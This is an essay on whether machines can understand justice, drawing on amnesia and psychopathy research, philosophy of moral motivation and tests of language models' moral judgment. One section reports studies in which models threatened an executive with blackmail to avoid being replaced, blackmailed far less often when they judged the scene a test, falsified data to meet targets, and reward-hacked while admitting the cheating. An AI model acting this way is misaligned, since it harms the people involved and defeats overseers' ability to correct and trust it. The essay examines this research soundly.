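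| Scenarios | Number | "Yes" from patients (%) | "Yes" from healthy men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | 57.8 | 61.6 |
| Impersonal | 11 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | 33.8 | 65.0 |

The groups differed clearly only on the high-conflict scenarios, where the patients accepted the killing in about four of the 13 cases and the healthy men in about eight. With so few participants and standard deviations of 13.9 and 18.6 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 50 percentage points.

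McCormick and colleagues also measured the men's skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. The patients had stronger responses than the healthy men to every type of scenario. Afterwards, the healthy men said they had been horrified at first by the thought of killing someone but had then pictured the scene and considered the lives they would save. The patients mostly said they had followed a gut feeling and had not pictured the scenes. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not imagine the later benefits vividly enough to overcome their horror.

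Men with a reduced ability to revisit the past and imagine scenes became more reluctant to harm anyone, and none of them would have left the injured man by the road. One would expect almost the opposite from Arvan's comparison with psychopaths. The men's answers to the high-conflict scenarios were unusual but not mistaken by any agreed standard, since many philosophers also reject killing one person to save several.

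The patients' explanations could be a sign of reduced understanding in Hills's sense, which requires giving reasons and applying them to similar cases. Many of the healthy men developed a general view during the session, for example that a sacrifice is acceptable if the victim is already dying. The patients judged each case separately, but they may have found it hard to form a general view because they could not recall their earlier answers. Someone who forgets his past verdicts will also find it harder to treat like cases alike, even if he knows that he should.

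Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, did not find this reluctance in people whose brain damage extended beyond the hippocampus. McCormick and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference. Some of these people may also have had damage to the amygdala, which is important for emotion. And participants were asked what is morally acceptable, which is a less personal question than what they would do.

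A later experiment helps to decide between these explanations. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, asked people with amnesia whether harmful actions were morally acceptable, wording the question both personally and abstractly. The wording made no difference. All but one of the patients were less willing than healthy people to accept harm for the sake of a greater good, and rated the actions as more emotionally intense. The exception had damage extending into the amygdala on both sides. These results favour the amygdala explanation, although one patient is weak evidence. Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that people need episodic simulation to weigh an action against its outcome, but even if they are right, weighing harms against benefits is only one part of moral judgment.

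Damage to the hippocampus leaves many other relevant abilities intact. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, reports that people with such damage do as well as others on tests of false beliefs and social blunders. They can also work out how events might have gone differently, as long as they do not have to picture a scene. In one study, researchers followed patients for two days and asked them on 20 occasions what they had just been thinking about. The patients' minds wandered as often as other people's, but their thoughts were nearly always about the present. They therefore seem to do little mental time travel in everyday life, yet they can still reason about what somebody knew and what would have happened if she had acted differently, as judgments of blame often require.

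The evidence has two limits. First, the five men in McCormick and colleagues' study had lost only part of their episodic memory, and they may have kept as much as moral judgment requires. Second, they had acquired their moral concepts before they fell ill. Judging by how long each had been ill, the youngest was about 18 when his illness began and the others were between 43 and 61. The study therefore shows that people can still use moral concepts after losing much of their episodic memory, but not that they could have acquired those concepts without it.

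People with developmental amnesia, whose memory problems date from early in life, would be a better test of acquisition. The review describes one who could infer what strangers were experiencing but had difficulty doing so for people they knew. This suggests that general knowledge is enough for understanding people in general, but that understanding a particular person may depend on remembering time spent with them. However, this is a single case, and it does not concern moral concepts. *How Imagination and Memory Shape the Moral Mind* argues that a full account of moral thinking has to include episodic memory, but acknowledges that researchers have only begun to study its influence.

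### Networks with an episodic store

A machine-learning system can keep information about the past in more than one form. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, explains that a basic network has no separate record of its training cases. Each case changed the weights slightly and survives only in how the network responds. Because all the cases share the same weights, training on something new can destroy what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

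Some researchers therefore gave game-playing networks an additional episodic store. Each time the system meets a situation, it saves a separate entry with the situation, the action it took and the reward that followed. It can use a new entry immediately, without changing any weights. To evaluate an action in a new situation, it finds the most similar entries and averages their rewards r, giving more weight w to entries that are more similar:

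value = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose such a system has stored ten Saturdays on which one picker gathered twice as much as the other and they divided the money by kilograms picked. On nine of them there was no promise and both were content, which counts as a reward of 1. On the other Saturday they had promised equal shares, and the division caused a quarrel, which counts as −1. Today they have again promised equal shares. If the system measures similarity mainly by kilograms, all ten entries get about the same weight, and dividing by kilograms has a value of (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. If it has learned that promises matter much more, it might give the Saturday with the promise a weight of 1 and the others 0.05 each. The value is then (0.45 − 1) / 1.45, or about −0.38.

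The system must already know which similarities matter, so the episodic store does not replace an understanding of justice. Averaging over similar cases is also the wrong way to treat a promise. Ana owes Ben half because she promised it to him, and she would owe it even if people in similar situations had broken their promises without trouble.

Shea argues that using explicit memories well requires a further ability, which he calls non-content-specific computation. A basic network learns what to do with particular kinds of input, and what it learns about one kind may not help with another. A non-content-specific step works the same way whatever the content. "Give people what you promised them" is such a rule because it applies to half the money, two crates of apples or a turn with the ladder. Shea thinks human thought combines both styles of computation. A system that did the same could look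 up what Ana promised and apply the rule, even if nobody had made that promise before.

### Memory in language models

A language model's parameters store what it learned in training. This can include information about particular events, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but that information comes from what others wrote, as it does for people born after the crisis. The parameters normally stay the same while people use the model, so they contain nothing about what one person said to another last Saturday.

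The model can also use its context, which is all the text it takes in before producing the next token, including the conversation so far. If Ben mentions the promise, the model can take it into account, just as the men with amnesia could use the facts on the screen. But the context has a limited size, and a new conversation starts without the old one unless a program saves it. In a long task, software may replace earlier text with a summary, which might leave out the promise and record only that Ana and Ben "discussed pay".

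Many agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, therefore keep records outside the model and search them when necessary. One common method converts every note into a list of numbers, a vector, so that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program converts the current question in the same way and measures how close it is to each note:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

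Here a is the question's vector, b is the note's vector, and the result is 1 if they point in the same direction. The program then copies the most similar notes into the context.

An agent may fail to retrieve a promise even if it has saved it. Suppose Ana writes, "We picked 40 and 20 kg and got 90 euros. How much does each of us get?" Notes about weights and prices from earlier weeks may match her question more closely than the note "Ben and I will go halves next time". An agent that understood how agreements affect fair division would have a reason to search again for any agreement between Ana and Ben. So a grasp of justice can help a system find the relevant memory as well as use it.

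Errors at different stages compound. If an agent wrote down 95% of promises, found 90% of those notes when they mattered and applied 95% of those correctly, it would take about 81% of promises into account (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). Supplying the missing note and asking again would show whether a wrong answer came from poor memory or from a poor grasp of promising.

Research on amnesia suggests that written records could make up for much of what a system without episodic memory lacks. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2018) reports that four people with hippocampal damage could tell coherent stories when a picture book supplied the details. They seemed to have trouble producing details, not connecting them. A language model with an accurate record of last Saturday is in a similar position, and it doesn't need to relive the conversation to divide the 90 euros.

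Without a record, a model may invent details, which is worse than forgetting. Some patients with damage to the lower front of the brain confabulate, meaning they sincerely describe events that never happened. Language models also sometimes produce plausible details that have no basis in their records. A judge who knows she has forgotten what Ana and Ben agreed can ask them. If she instead "remembers" a promise that nobody made, she may wrongly order Ana to pay Ben 15 euros.

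## Emotion, motivation and having something at stake

A judge might know about every crate in the orchard and the promise Ana made last Saturday, and still not care whether Ben gets his 45 euros. Most people would call her cold, and some philosophers would add that she does not fully understand the word "unjust". If they are right, a machine that cares about nothing cannot understand justice, even if it sorts every case correctly and explains every verdict.

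Caring about Ben's share can mean feeling something on his behalf, such as anger, or being disposed to do something about it. The two usually go together, but a tired official may correct an underpayment without feeling anything, and someone may weep over an injustice and do nothing about it. Philosophers who tie understanding to caring mostly mean the disposition to act, while people who doubt that machines can understand justice often mean the feeling.

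### Internalism and the amoralist

Motivational internalism is the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains, internalists allow that a stronger desire may override this motivation. Ana can therefore judge that she ought to pay Ben and still keep the money. But if she has no inclination to pay him, an internalist will say that she has not really made the judgment. Motivational externalists think that the link between judgment and motivation depends on a further desire, such as the desire to be a decent person, which most but not all people have.

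Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, illustrates the appeal of internalism with a man who cannot decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. He then says he is going home to bed, because he does not see why this gives him any motive to vote. Most people would find his answer baffling and might doubt that his friend had convinced him.

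In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith based an argument for internalism on how people's motivation changes when their moral judgments do. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics comes to think that abortion is permissible, people expect her to stop protesting. Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by saying she has a general desire to do whatever is right. He objected that good people care directly about justice and about their friends. Externalists reply that a good person can have both kinds of concern. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggests that someone may first help a stranger out of a desire to be moral, and then come to want to help for its own sake.

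Michael Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the puzzle behind this dispute as three claims that seem inconsistent:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts.
2. Someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, other things being equal.
3. Motivation requires both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and these are distinct states.

Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up, and each choice implies something different about a system that calls a division unjust but is entirely unmoved.

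| Philosopher | Claim rejected | What follows for the unmoved system |
|---|---|---|
| A. J. Ayer | 1 | It has made no moral judgment, because such judgments express attitudes |
| Philippa Foot | 2 | It may have judged sincerely and simply lack the relevant desire |
| John McDowell | 3 | It has not fully grasped the situation, because a full grasp would move it |
| Michael Smith | None | It is irrational, or has not made a moral judgment |

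Smith can keep all three claims because he thinks a moral judgment is a belief about what everyone would want if they were fully rational. Someone who has this belief but lacks the matching desire is then irrational by her own standards. In 1994 he also thought that philosophers with rival analyses must be wrong about the moral concepts they used. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) no longer insists on this, because ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If so, some people's concept of injustice may require motivation while other people's does not.

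The main challenge to internalism is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgments but is indifferent to them. Bromwich discusses Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger with almost no trouble to himself. Patrick agrees that he is morally obliged to help and that the injustice is enormous, but he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards. Externalists accept that Patrick sincerely judges that he ought to help, even though he isn't motivated to do so.

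R. M. Hare thought that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. For example, an unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell a court that his act was "wrong" and mean only that other people call it wrong. Smith likewise says that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

Hare's diagnosis seems to suit language models, which learn moral words from how other people use them. But someone who used "unjust" only to report majority opinion could not sincerely call a division unjust if everybody accepted it. A model that gives reasons against a popular verdict is therefore doing more than the criminal in court. One could reply that the model is only reporting what a critic of the majority would say. But if it can report every step of every such argument and apply the steps to new cases, it is hard to say what it fails to understand. The only remaining difference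 may be that it does not care, and whether that is a failure of understanding is the point in dispute.

Ordinary amoralists are also more plausible than Patrick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has worked for 20 years to help the sick and poor, decides that she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue. She still judges that she ought to, and it would be odd to say that she no longer understands the word "ought". Some internalists therefore accept a weaker thesis that requires only that related moral judgments come with motivation, whether the person's own earlier judgments or, in a communal version, those of the people around her.

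A language model learned the word "unjust" from people who were often angry about injustice and tried to stop it. Under the communal version, if the model belongs to their community, its judgments could count as moral judgments even if it were never moved itself. Whether it belongs is also the open question in Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about reference.

Bromwich defends the stronger thesis by questioning the evidence that Patrick understands. Externalists point out that he applies "wrong" to the same acts as everybody else. She replies with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert applies the word "sofa" as reliably as anyone, but he doesn't understand what a sofa is, because he believes that sofas are works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse if somebody sat on them.

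The example shows that correct sorting is not enough for understanding, as Hills would agree, but it does not show that the missing element is motivation. Albert reveals his confusion as soon as he talks about sofas, whereas Patrick may say nothing strange about injustice. Bromwich accepts this difference and answers that an internalist can appeal to other theories, such as the view that moral judgments are not beliefs. But an opponent who rejects those theories has no reason to think Patrick misunderstands anything. So the claim that nobody grasps "unjust" without being moved rests on disputed views about what moral judgments are. A list of things that unmoved people fail to understand would support it better.

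### Psychopathy and brain injury

Psychologists have looked for such failures in people with psychopathy, a condition marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and persistent disregard for others. *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (Blair, 1995) tested whether people with the condition distinguish moral rules from conventions, as Railton's three- and four-year-olds did when they refused to jab a neighbour with a pencil. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of British high-security hospitals. Each man heard short stories about schoolchildren. In some, a child hurt another or damaged property, and in others, a child broke a convention, for instance by talking in class. Blair asked whether the act was all right, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher had allowed it.

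The other inmates mostly said that a teacher's permission made the conventional acts acceptable but not the harmful ones. The psychopaths tended to say that both kinds remained wrong. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why a harmful act was wrong. Blair had expected them to make the opposite mistake and treat harming someone as a mere breach of convention. He suggested that they may have called everything wrong to seem reformed. If so, their answers are weak evidence of whether they could tell the two kinds of act apart.

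Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, changed the task so that calling everything wrong would not help. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to say which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. A sample of this size gave the researchers about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so they could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

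*Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people judged moral dilemmas. All three groups judged harm that involved physical contact less permissible than harm at a distance, even when both kinds of harm saved more lives, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. This similarity is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because a study with groups of 14 and 35 will miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

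The two later studies count against the view that psychopaths cannot tell moral wrongs from other wrongs. They provide less evidence about understanding in Hills's sense, because participants only had to classify acts. Blair's finding about victims' welfare is the only result here that concerns reasons, and it comes from ten men. Psychopaths are also not a pure test of internalism, since few of them are indifferent to every moral consideration.

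Some philosophers appeal instead to people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that these patients refute internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she described them as reasoning about moral questions at a normal level and agreeing with other people's verdicts, but often failing to act accordingly. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged pictures, which Roskies took as a sign that they lack motivation.

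Critics answer that the patients may have lost their moral concepts, or may use moral words only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. A more modest objection is that a missing skin response does not mean that motivation is missing too, since people do many things on purpose without one. Like the men with amnesia, most of these patients also learned what "wrong" means before their injury. Their cases may show that a person can keep a moral concept after losing much of the emotion that went with it, but not that someone could acquire the concept without that emotion, as a language model would have to.

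### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) draws on the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. In his main example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue it, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

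Sparrow thinks that Adam has hardly thought. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a reliable mechanic decide how to repair his car. Neither is shallow, because it does not matter who solves a problem in arithmetic or engineering, but Adam's problem is his own to solve. If he later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision, and the quality of the app will not comfort him.

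Adam may still ask for advice, but Sparrow thinks its value depends on who gives it. A sentence worth hearing from someone who has faced a similar choice and speaks with full seriousness may be banal when printed on a tea towel. Gaita describes such a person as standing behind her words. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot do this because it has no life that could show what it has learned, and no face or body by which others could tell whether its words are sincere or glib. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish.

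This part of the argument, which is about authority, gives Adam a reason not to defer to the app, but deferring to a panel of human experts would be shallow in the same way. Hills's Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because her friend Mary says so, makes a similar mistake with a human adviser. Authority matters less when the adviser gives a reason that the listener can assess. If a language model tells Ana that Ben turned down other work because she had promised him half, she can check whether this is true and see for herself why it matters. Sparrow allows that a machine can help in the way a book can, and people have learned a great deal about justice from books, including books by authors they knew nothing about.

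Sparrow connects authority with understanding by saying that people's lives show whether they grasp what is at stake. This treats how a person lives as evidence of understanding. Lacking that evidence might leave us unable to tell whether a machine understands, but it would not show that the machine doesn't, unless nothing else could count as evidence. Explanations and verdicts on unfamiliar cases also seem to count as evidence.

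Sparrow also argues that a decision can be a machine's own only if it makes sense to say that the machine could feel remorse, that guilt could blight its life, or that forgiveness could transform it. This helps specify Brian Cantwell Smith's requirement that a system with judgment have something at stake. Ana has to live as someone who cheated Ben, whereas a model that advised her to do it may have no memory of the conversation the next day. Sparrow's point is a good reason to hold Ana responsible rather than the model. But a retired judge who reads about the dispute in a newspaper has nothing at stake in it either, and she can still understand it. Sparrow could reply that she has had a stake in other disputes, which leaves open whether a being that has never had a stake in anything could understand this one.

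### Wisdom without rules

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons ask whether a machine could meet Aristotle's very high standard of full moral virtue, which he distinguished from natural moral virtue. People with natural virtue habitually react to events with appropriate feelings and want to act well. A fully virtuous person also has *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which lets her see what to do when habits and general principles are not enough.

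Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could imitate natural virtue. It would lack the feelings, but with enough good examples it could learn to act as a well-brought-up person would in most situations. They call this "nice teenager level morality". They argue that it could go no further because a trained system can only extend the patterns in its training examples or follow the rules its makers trained it on. They hold that practical wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule, and that no set of if-then instructions captures this, since the only general rule would be to do what a wise person would do.

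Their examples are conflicts of values, such as whether to tell a painful truth or a kind lie. They say machine-learning systems cannot assign non-arbitrary weights to competing principles. The orchard example has such a conflict when the agreement to go by weight gives Ben 30 euros but his medicine costs 40. A wise person might notice that Ana could keep to the agreement and lend him 10 euros, so she would not have to decide whether promises outweigh needs.

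Language models can make suggestions like this. Groff and Symons discuss systems from about 2022, including a chatbot that DeepMind had trained on 19 rules and that could not settle conflicts between those rules. Current models discuss such conflicts at length, and researchers can test whether they weigh the considerations consistently. A network also does not need a moral rule for each verdict. Its calculations follow exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody can read them as a list of instructions such as "if someone needs medicine, set aside the agreement".

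Groff and Symons would probably answer that the problem is more fundamental. They think anyone who believes in practical wisdom must accept powers that do not consist in regular sequences of events, and that no program could have such a power. A philosopher who thinks the human brain also works by regular processes will either reject this metaphysical claim or conclude that people lack practical wisdom too. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument about learning raises another difficulty, because if wise verdicts followed no pattern at all, it is unclear how young people could learn from wise people's example.

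The argument is mainly about agency, since full virtue combines judging well with wanting and acting well. Only the part about discerning what to do concerns understanding, and even that part sets a standard most people do not reach. Nice teenagers understand a good deal about justice, and so do many adults who would handle Ben's medicine badly.

### Agency without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that none of the four main abilities that moral agency requires depends on phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain.

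The first is acting intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on the board with, without feeling anything. The second is having moral concepts. A being that never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could still know that those who feel pain want it to stop, that pain affects what they do and how, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

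The third ability is responding to moral reasons. People often notice that an act is wrong because it makes them uncomfortable, but they can also work this out from a description. The fourth is moral understanding, for which Semler uses Hills's list. Semler points out that people regularly understand wrongs they have not experienced. A man can understand why it matters how a workplace treats women, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though nobody can imagine being one.

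Opponents may reply that all these people have felt something. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a being needs some experience of pleasure and pain, though not of every kind, to be a competent moral agent. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her conclusion is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why a small amount of experience would make such a difference. If the only pain Ana has ever felt is a headache, it is not obvious how that helps her understand what it is like to be a refugee.

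Semler also imagines a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. It harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. But the example assumes that a being without feelings could do all this. Someone who thinks feelings help people notice what matters will doubt that assumption, at least for beings built like humans.

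Psychopaths are a difficult case for Semler because they can often work out what others feel but do not share the feeling. Elisa Aaltola concludes that sharing others' feelings is necessary for moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who act badly, or that their problems may come from poor self-control. She does not present new data to decide between these explanations.

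Her conclusion is about agency, but her argument also bears on understanding and motivation. She agrees that a moral agent must be motivated, and suggests that a being without consciousness could want other people to do well. If so, a machine could satisfy an internalist without emotions. It would need states that push it towards paying Ben what he is owed. Whether it has them depends on its behaviour and inner workings.

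### When someone mentions a feeling

Emotion also enters moral judgment through the people who describe a case. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a narrator's feelings change models' verdicts. They used 4,678 disputed everyday situations from a collection based largely on online posts, and 1,008 claims about what people deserve from the hard justice cases in ETHICS. GPT-5.1 rewrote each one twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, the same purchase became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy." Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

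Each ETHICS group has two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, its being one's birthday is a reasonable ground for expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner, but having cheated on him is not. Saim and Jiang gave all four claims in a group the same emotion. They counted a flip when the emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion | Flips, positive (%) | Flips, negative (%) |
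|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.76 | −1.30 | 11 | 20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +0.90 | −1.09 | 18 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.74 | −0.13 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.79 | −0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.15 | −0.42 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.06 | −0.44 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.22 | −0.29 | 4 | 3 |

There are 252 groups, so 20% is about 50 flips and 3% is about eight. The two smallest models were the most easily swayed, and the two strongest rarely reversed an order. Systems released since then may be even steadier.

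Adding an emotion can justify a different rating. One of the templates, "Out of [emotion]", gives the narrator a motive, and people reasonably judge an act done out of compassion differently from the same act done out of anger. In the everyday situations, remorse raised the models' ratings and relief lowered them. This would make sense if remorse suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong and relief suggests that she expected trouble. The flips are more worrying, because adding the same emotion to all four claims gives no reason to reverse their order.

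Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the everyday situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so negative emotions lowered most models' ratings but not people's. But without one of the four raters, the rise with negative emotions shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.04. The human raters also saw every version of a situation and could have noticed that only the feeling had changed, while the models rated each version separately. The contrast between people and models is therefore much less certain than the differences among the models.

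These results concern feelings that a narrator reports, so they neither show nor rule out that a model has feelings of its own. They are relevant to understanding because someone who grasps why a claim is reasonable should still recognize that reason when the speaker mentions being sad.

### Judging an act wrong and doing it

A system's motivation shows in what it does, and some language models have described an act as wrong and then done it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one experiment, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It could stop him by threatening to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In their written reasoning, models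 often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical but went ahead because it served their goal.

The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and a model might have treated it as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. One result counts against this explanation. In a version where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was a test.

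*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under more ordinary pressure. Each of its 40 tasks set a performance target that an agent could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule, for example by falsifying data. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across models. When later asked to assess their own actions, the models often judged them unethical. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported something similar in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). After OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a programming task, METR asked it ten times whether its solution was what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

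All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones against such behaviour. But the results show that a language model can make a correct moral judgment and still act against it. This is a different inconsistency from one between a model's stated values and its verdicts.

An internalist could say that the models resemble either Dishaw's weak-willed manager or the manager who can explain the wrong but gives it no weight. A single act isn't enough to tell which, but comparing an agent's choices with and without an agreement can be. Suppose an agent sells the apples and divides the money, with instructions to earn as much as possible for Ana, who picked twice as much as Ben. In some runs Ana and Ben have agreed to split the money equally, and in others they have no agreement. If the agent gives Ana 60 euros in 90% of both kinds of run, and calls this unjust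 whenever there was an agreement, its judgment doesn't affect what it does. If it gives her 60 euros in 90% of runs without an agreement but only 40% of runs with one, it gives the agreement some weight, though often not enough to change the division.

Even then, the agent might care about being caught rather than about Ben. Researchers would also have to compare runs in which it has reason to think someone is checking with runs in which it does not. The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% suggests why this matters, although believing the scene is unreal may change behaviour for reasons other than fear of a bad mark.

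### Anthropic's constitution

Some developers now rely on their models to understand ethical words and act on them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have and is used in training them. The document says that Claude should be good, wise and honest, but it does not define "good" or "ethical" or choose a moral theory. It uses these words in their ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to involve. It also puts skill in handling real situations ahead of skill in moral theory.

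Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but keeps firm rules for a few cases with very high stakes. A rule can fail in unforeseen situations, and it can teach a model the wrong motive. In an example from Anthropic's constitution, a model learns to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional matters, even when this is not in the person's interest. The model might then come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

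This approach needs understanding, because an instruction to be fair contains no list of fair acts. Suppose Ana asks Claude to write Ben a message saying his share is 18 euros, and mentions in passing that some of Ben's crates are still under the tarpaulin. No rule about apples would help here, so Claude has to see that the message would mislead Ben about what he is owed, and that this would be dishonest and unfair. If Claude had learned only to sort familiar cases, the constitution would guide it only in those cases.

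The approach also requires the model to be motivated to act on what it understands. A model with Patrick's attitude could read the constitution, explain correctly what fairness requires and write the message anyway. One that used "good" in Hare's inverted commas would know what Anthropic calls good, but might act on it only while it expected Anthropic to check. Anthropic gives reasons for most of what the constitution asks, in the hope that Claude will accept the values as its own. But giving reasons mainly improves understanding, and the experiments with blackmail and performance targets show that a model can state a reason and act against it. Training has to connect understanding to motivation, and researchers can tell whether it has done so only from the model's conduct.

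In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally asks the model to put safety before its other ethical judgments when they conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. A model that misunderstood "fair" would need a different correction from one that understood the word but was not motivated to act on it, and people would have to be able to correct either one.

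## Testing whether models judge for the right reasons

People can't correct a model's misunderstanding of "fair" until they notice it, and the model's verdicts may not reveal it. A model may call it unjust for Ana to keep 60 euros because she broke an agreement, because similar stories usually end that way, or because the user sounds annoyed with her. In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argued in Nature that existing tests cannot distinguish between such reasons. They wrote that these tests measure moral performance, or whether a model gives appropriate verdicts, but that people who rely on a model also need to know about its moral competence, or whether it gives those verdicts for the right reasons. UAB Reporter (2026), which covers research at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, described the argument in an article about one of the co-authors,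 the philosopher Joshua May.

The distinction matters because nobody can test every case in advance. A system that allocates donated organs will be used for patients unlike any in its tests. Haas and colleagues think that evidence of competence would be the best reason to expect good answers in those cases.

### Obstacles to a good test

Models can imitate reasoning they have read. Their training text includes moral problems that experts wrote for people, with answers and commentary, so a good answer to one of these problems may be only recall. Morality also involves many interacting considerations. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but not if it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system has to know which of these facts matter. Moral norms also differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest a worldwide effort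 to write tests for particular cultures. They do not think a cleverer question can overcome this variation.

May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. His argument supports the more cautious conclusion that, if nobody has an adequate test of moral competence, nobody has yet established whether models have it, even those that score well.

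### Three kinds of question

To check that a model isn't just recalling answers, Haas and colleagues propose testing it on unfamiliar cases that invite the wrong answer. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. Suppose a man donates sperm so that his infertile father and his stepmother can have a child. He is then the biological father of his half-brother. This sounds like incest, and a model that imitates familiar verdicts may condemn the arrangement for that reason. But nobody has sex with a relative, and the donor and his stepmother share no recent ancestors, so the usual worries about abuse and inherited disease do not apply. Someone could still object that the child will be confused about his place in the family. The test is whether the model gives reasons that apply to this arrangement, rather than reasons that apply only to incest.

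A similar question about justice could describe an act that looks like theft. For example, Ana takes 15 euros from Ben's jacket while he is asleep, because he owes her the money and told her to collect it that way.

Researchers can also change one detail of the story at a time. The verdict on Ana's 60 euros should change if the agreement on halves is removed, but not if the picking moves from Saturday to Sunday. One such pair of changes proves little, because the simple classifier that used only whether Ana and Ben had agreed on halves and whether Ana kept 60 euros would pass both tests. Researchers have to vary many details, including some that seldom matter, such as who hid the ladder.

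The remaining kind of test keeps all the facts and changes only the wording or format. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could alter the moral preferences a model seemed to have. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, leading models of 2024 gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when researchers reformulated a dilemma.

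Some disagreement of this kind would occur without any change in wording. Suppose a model calls Ana's 60 euros unjust in 80% of attempts at exactly the same question. Two attempts will then give different verdicts this often:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

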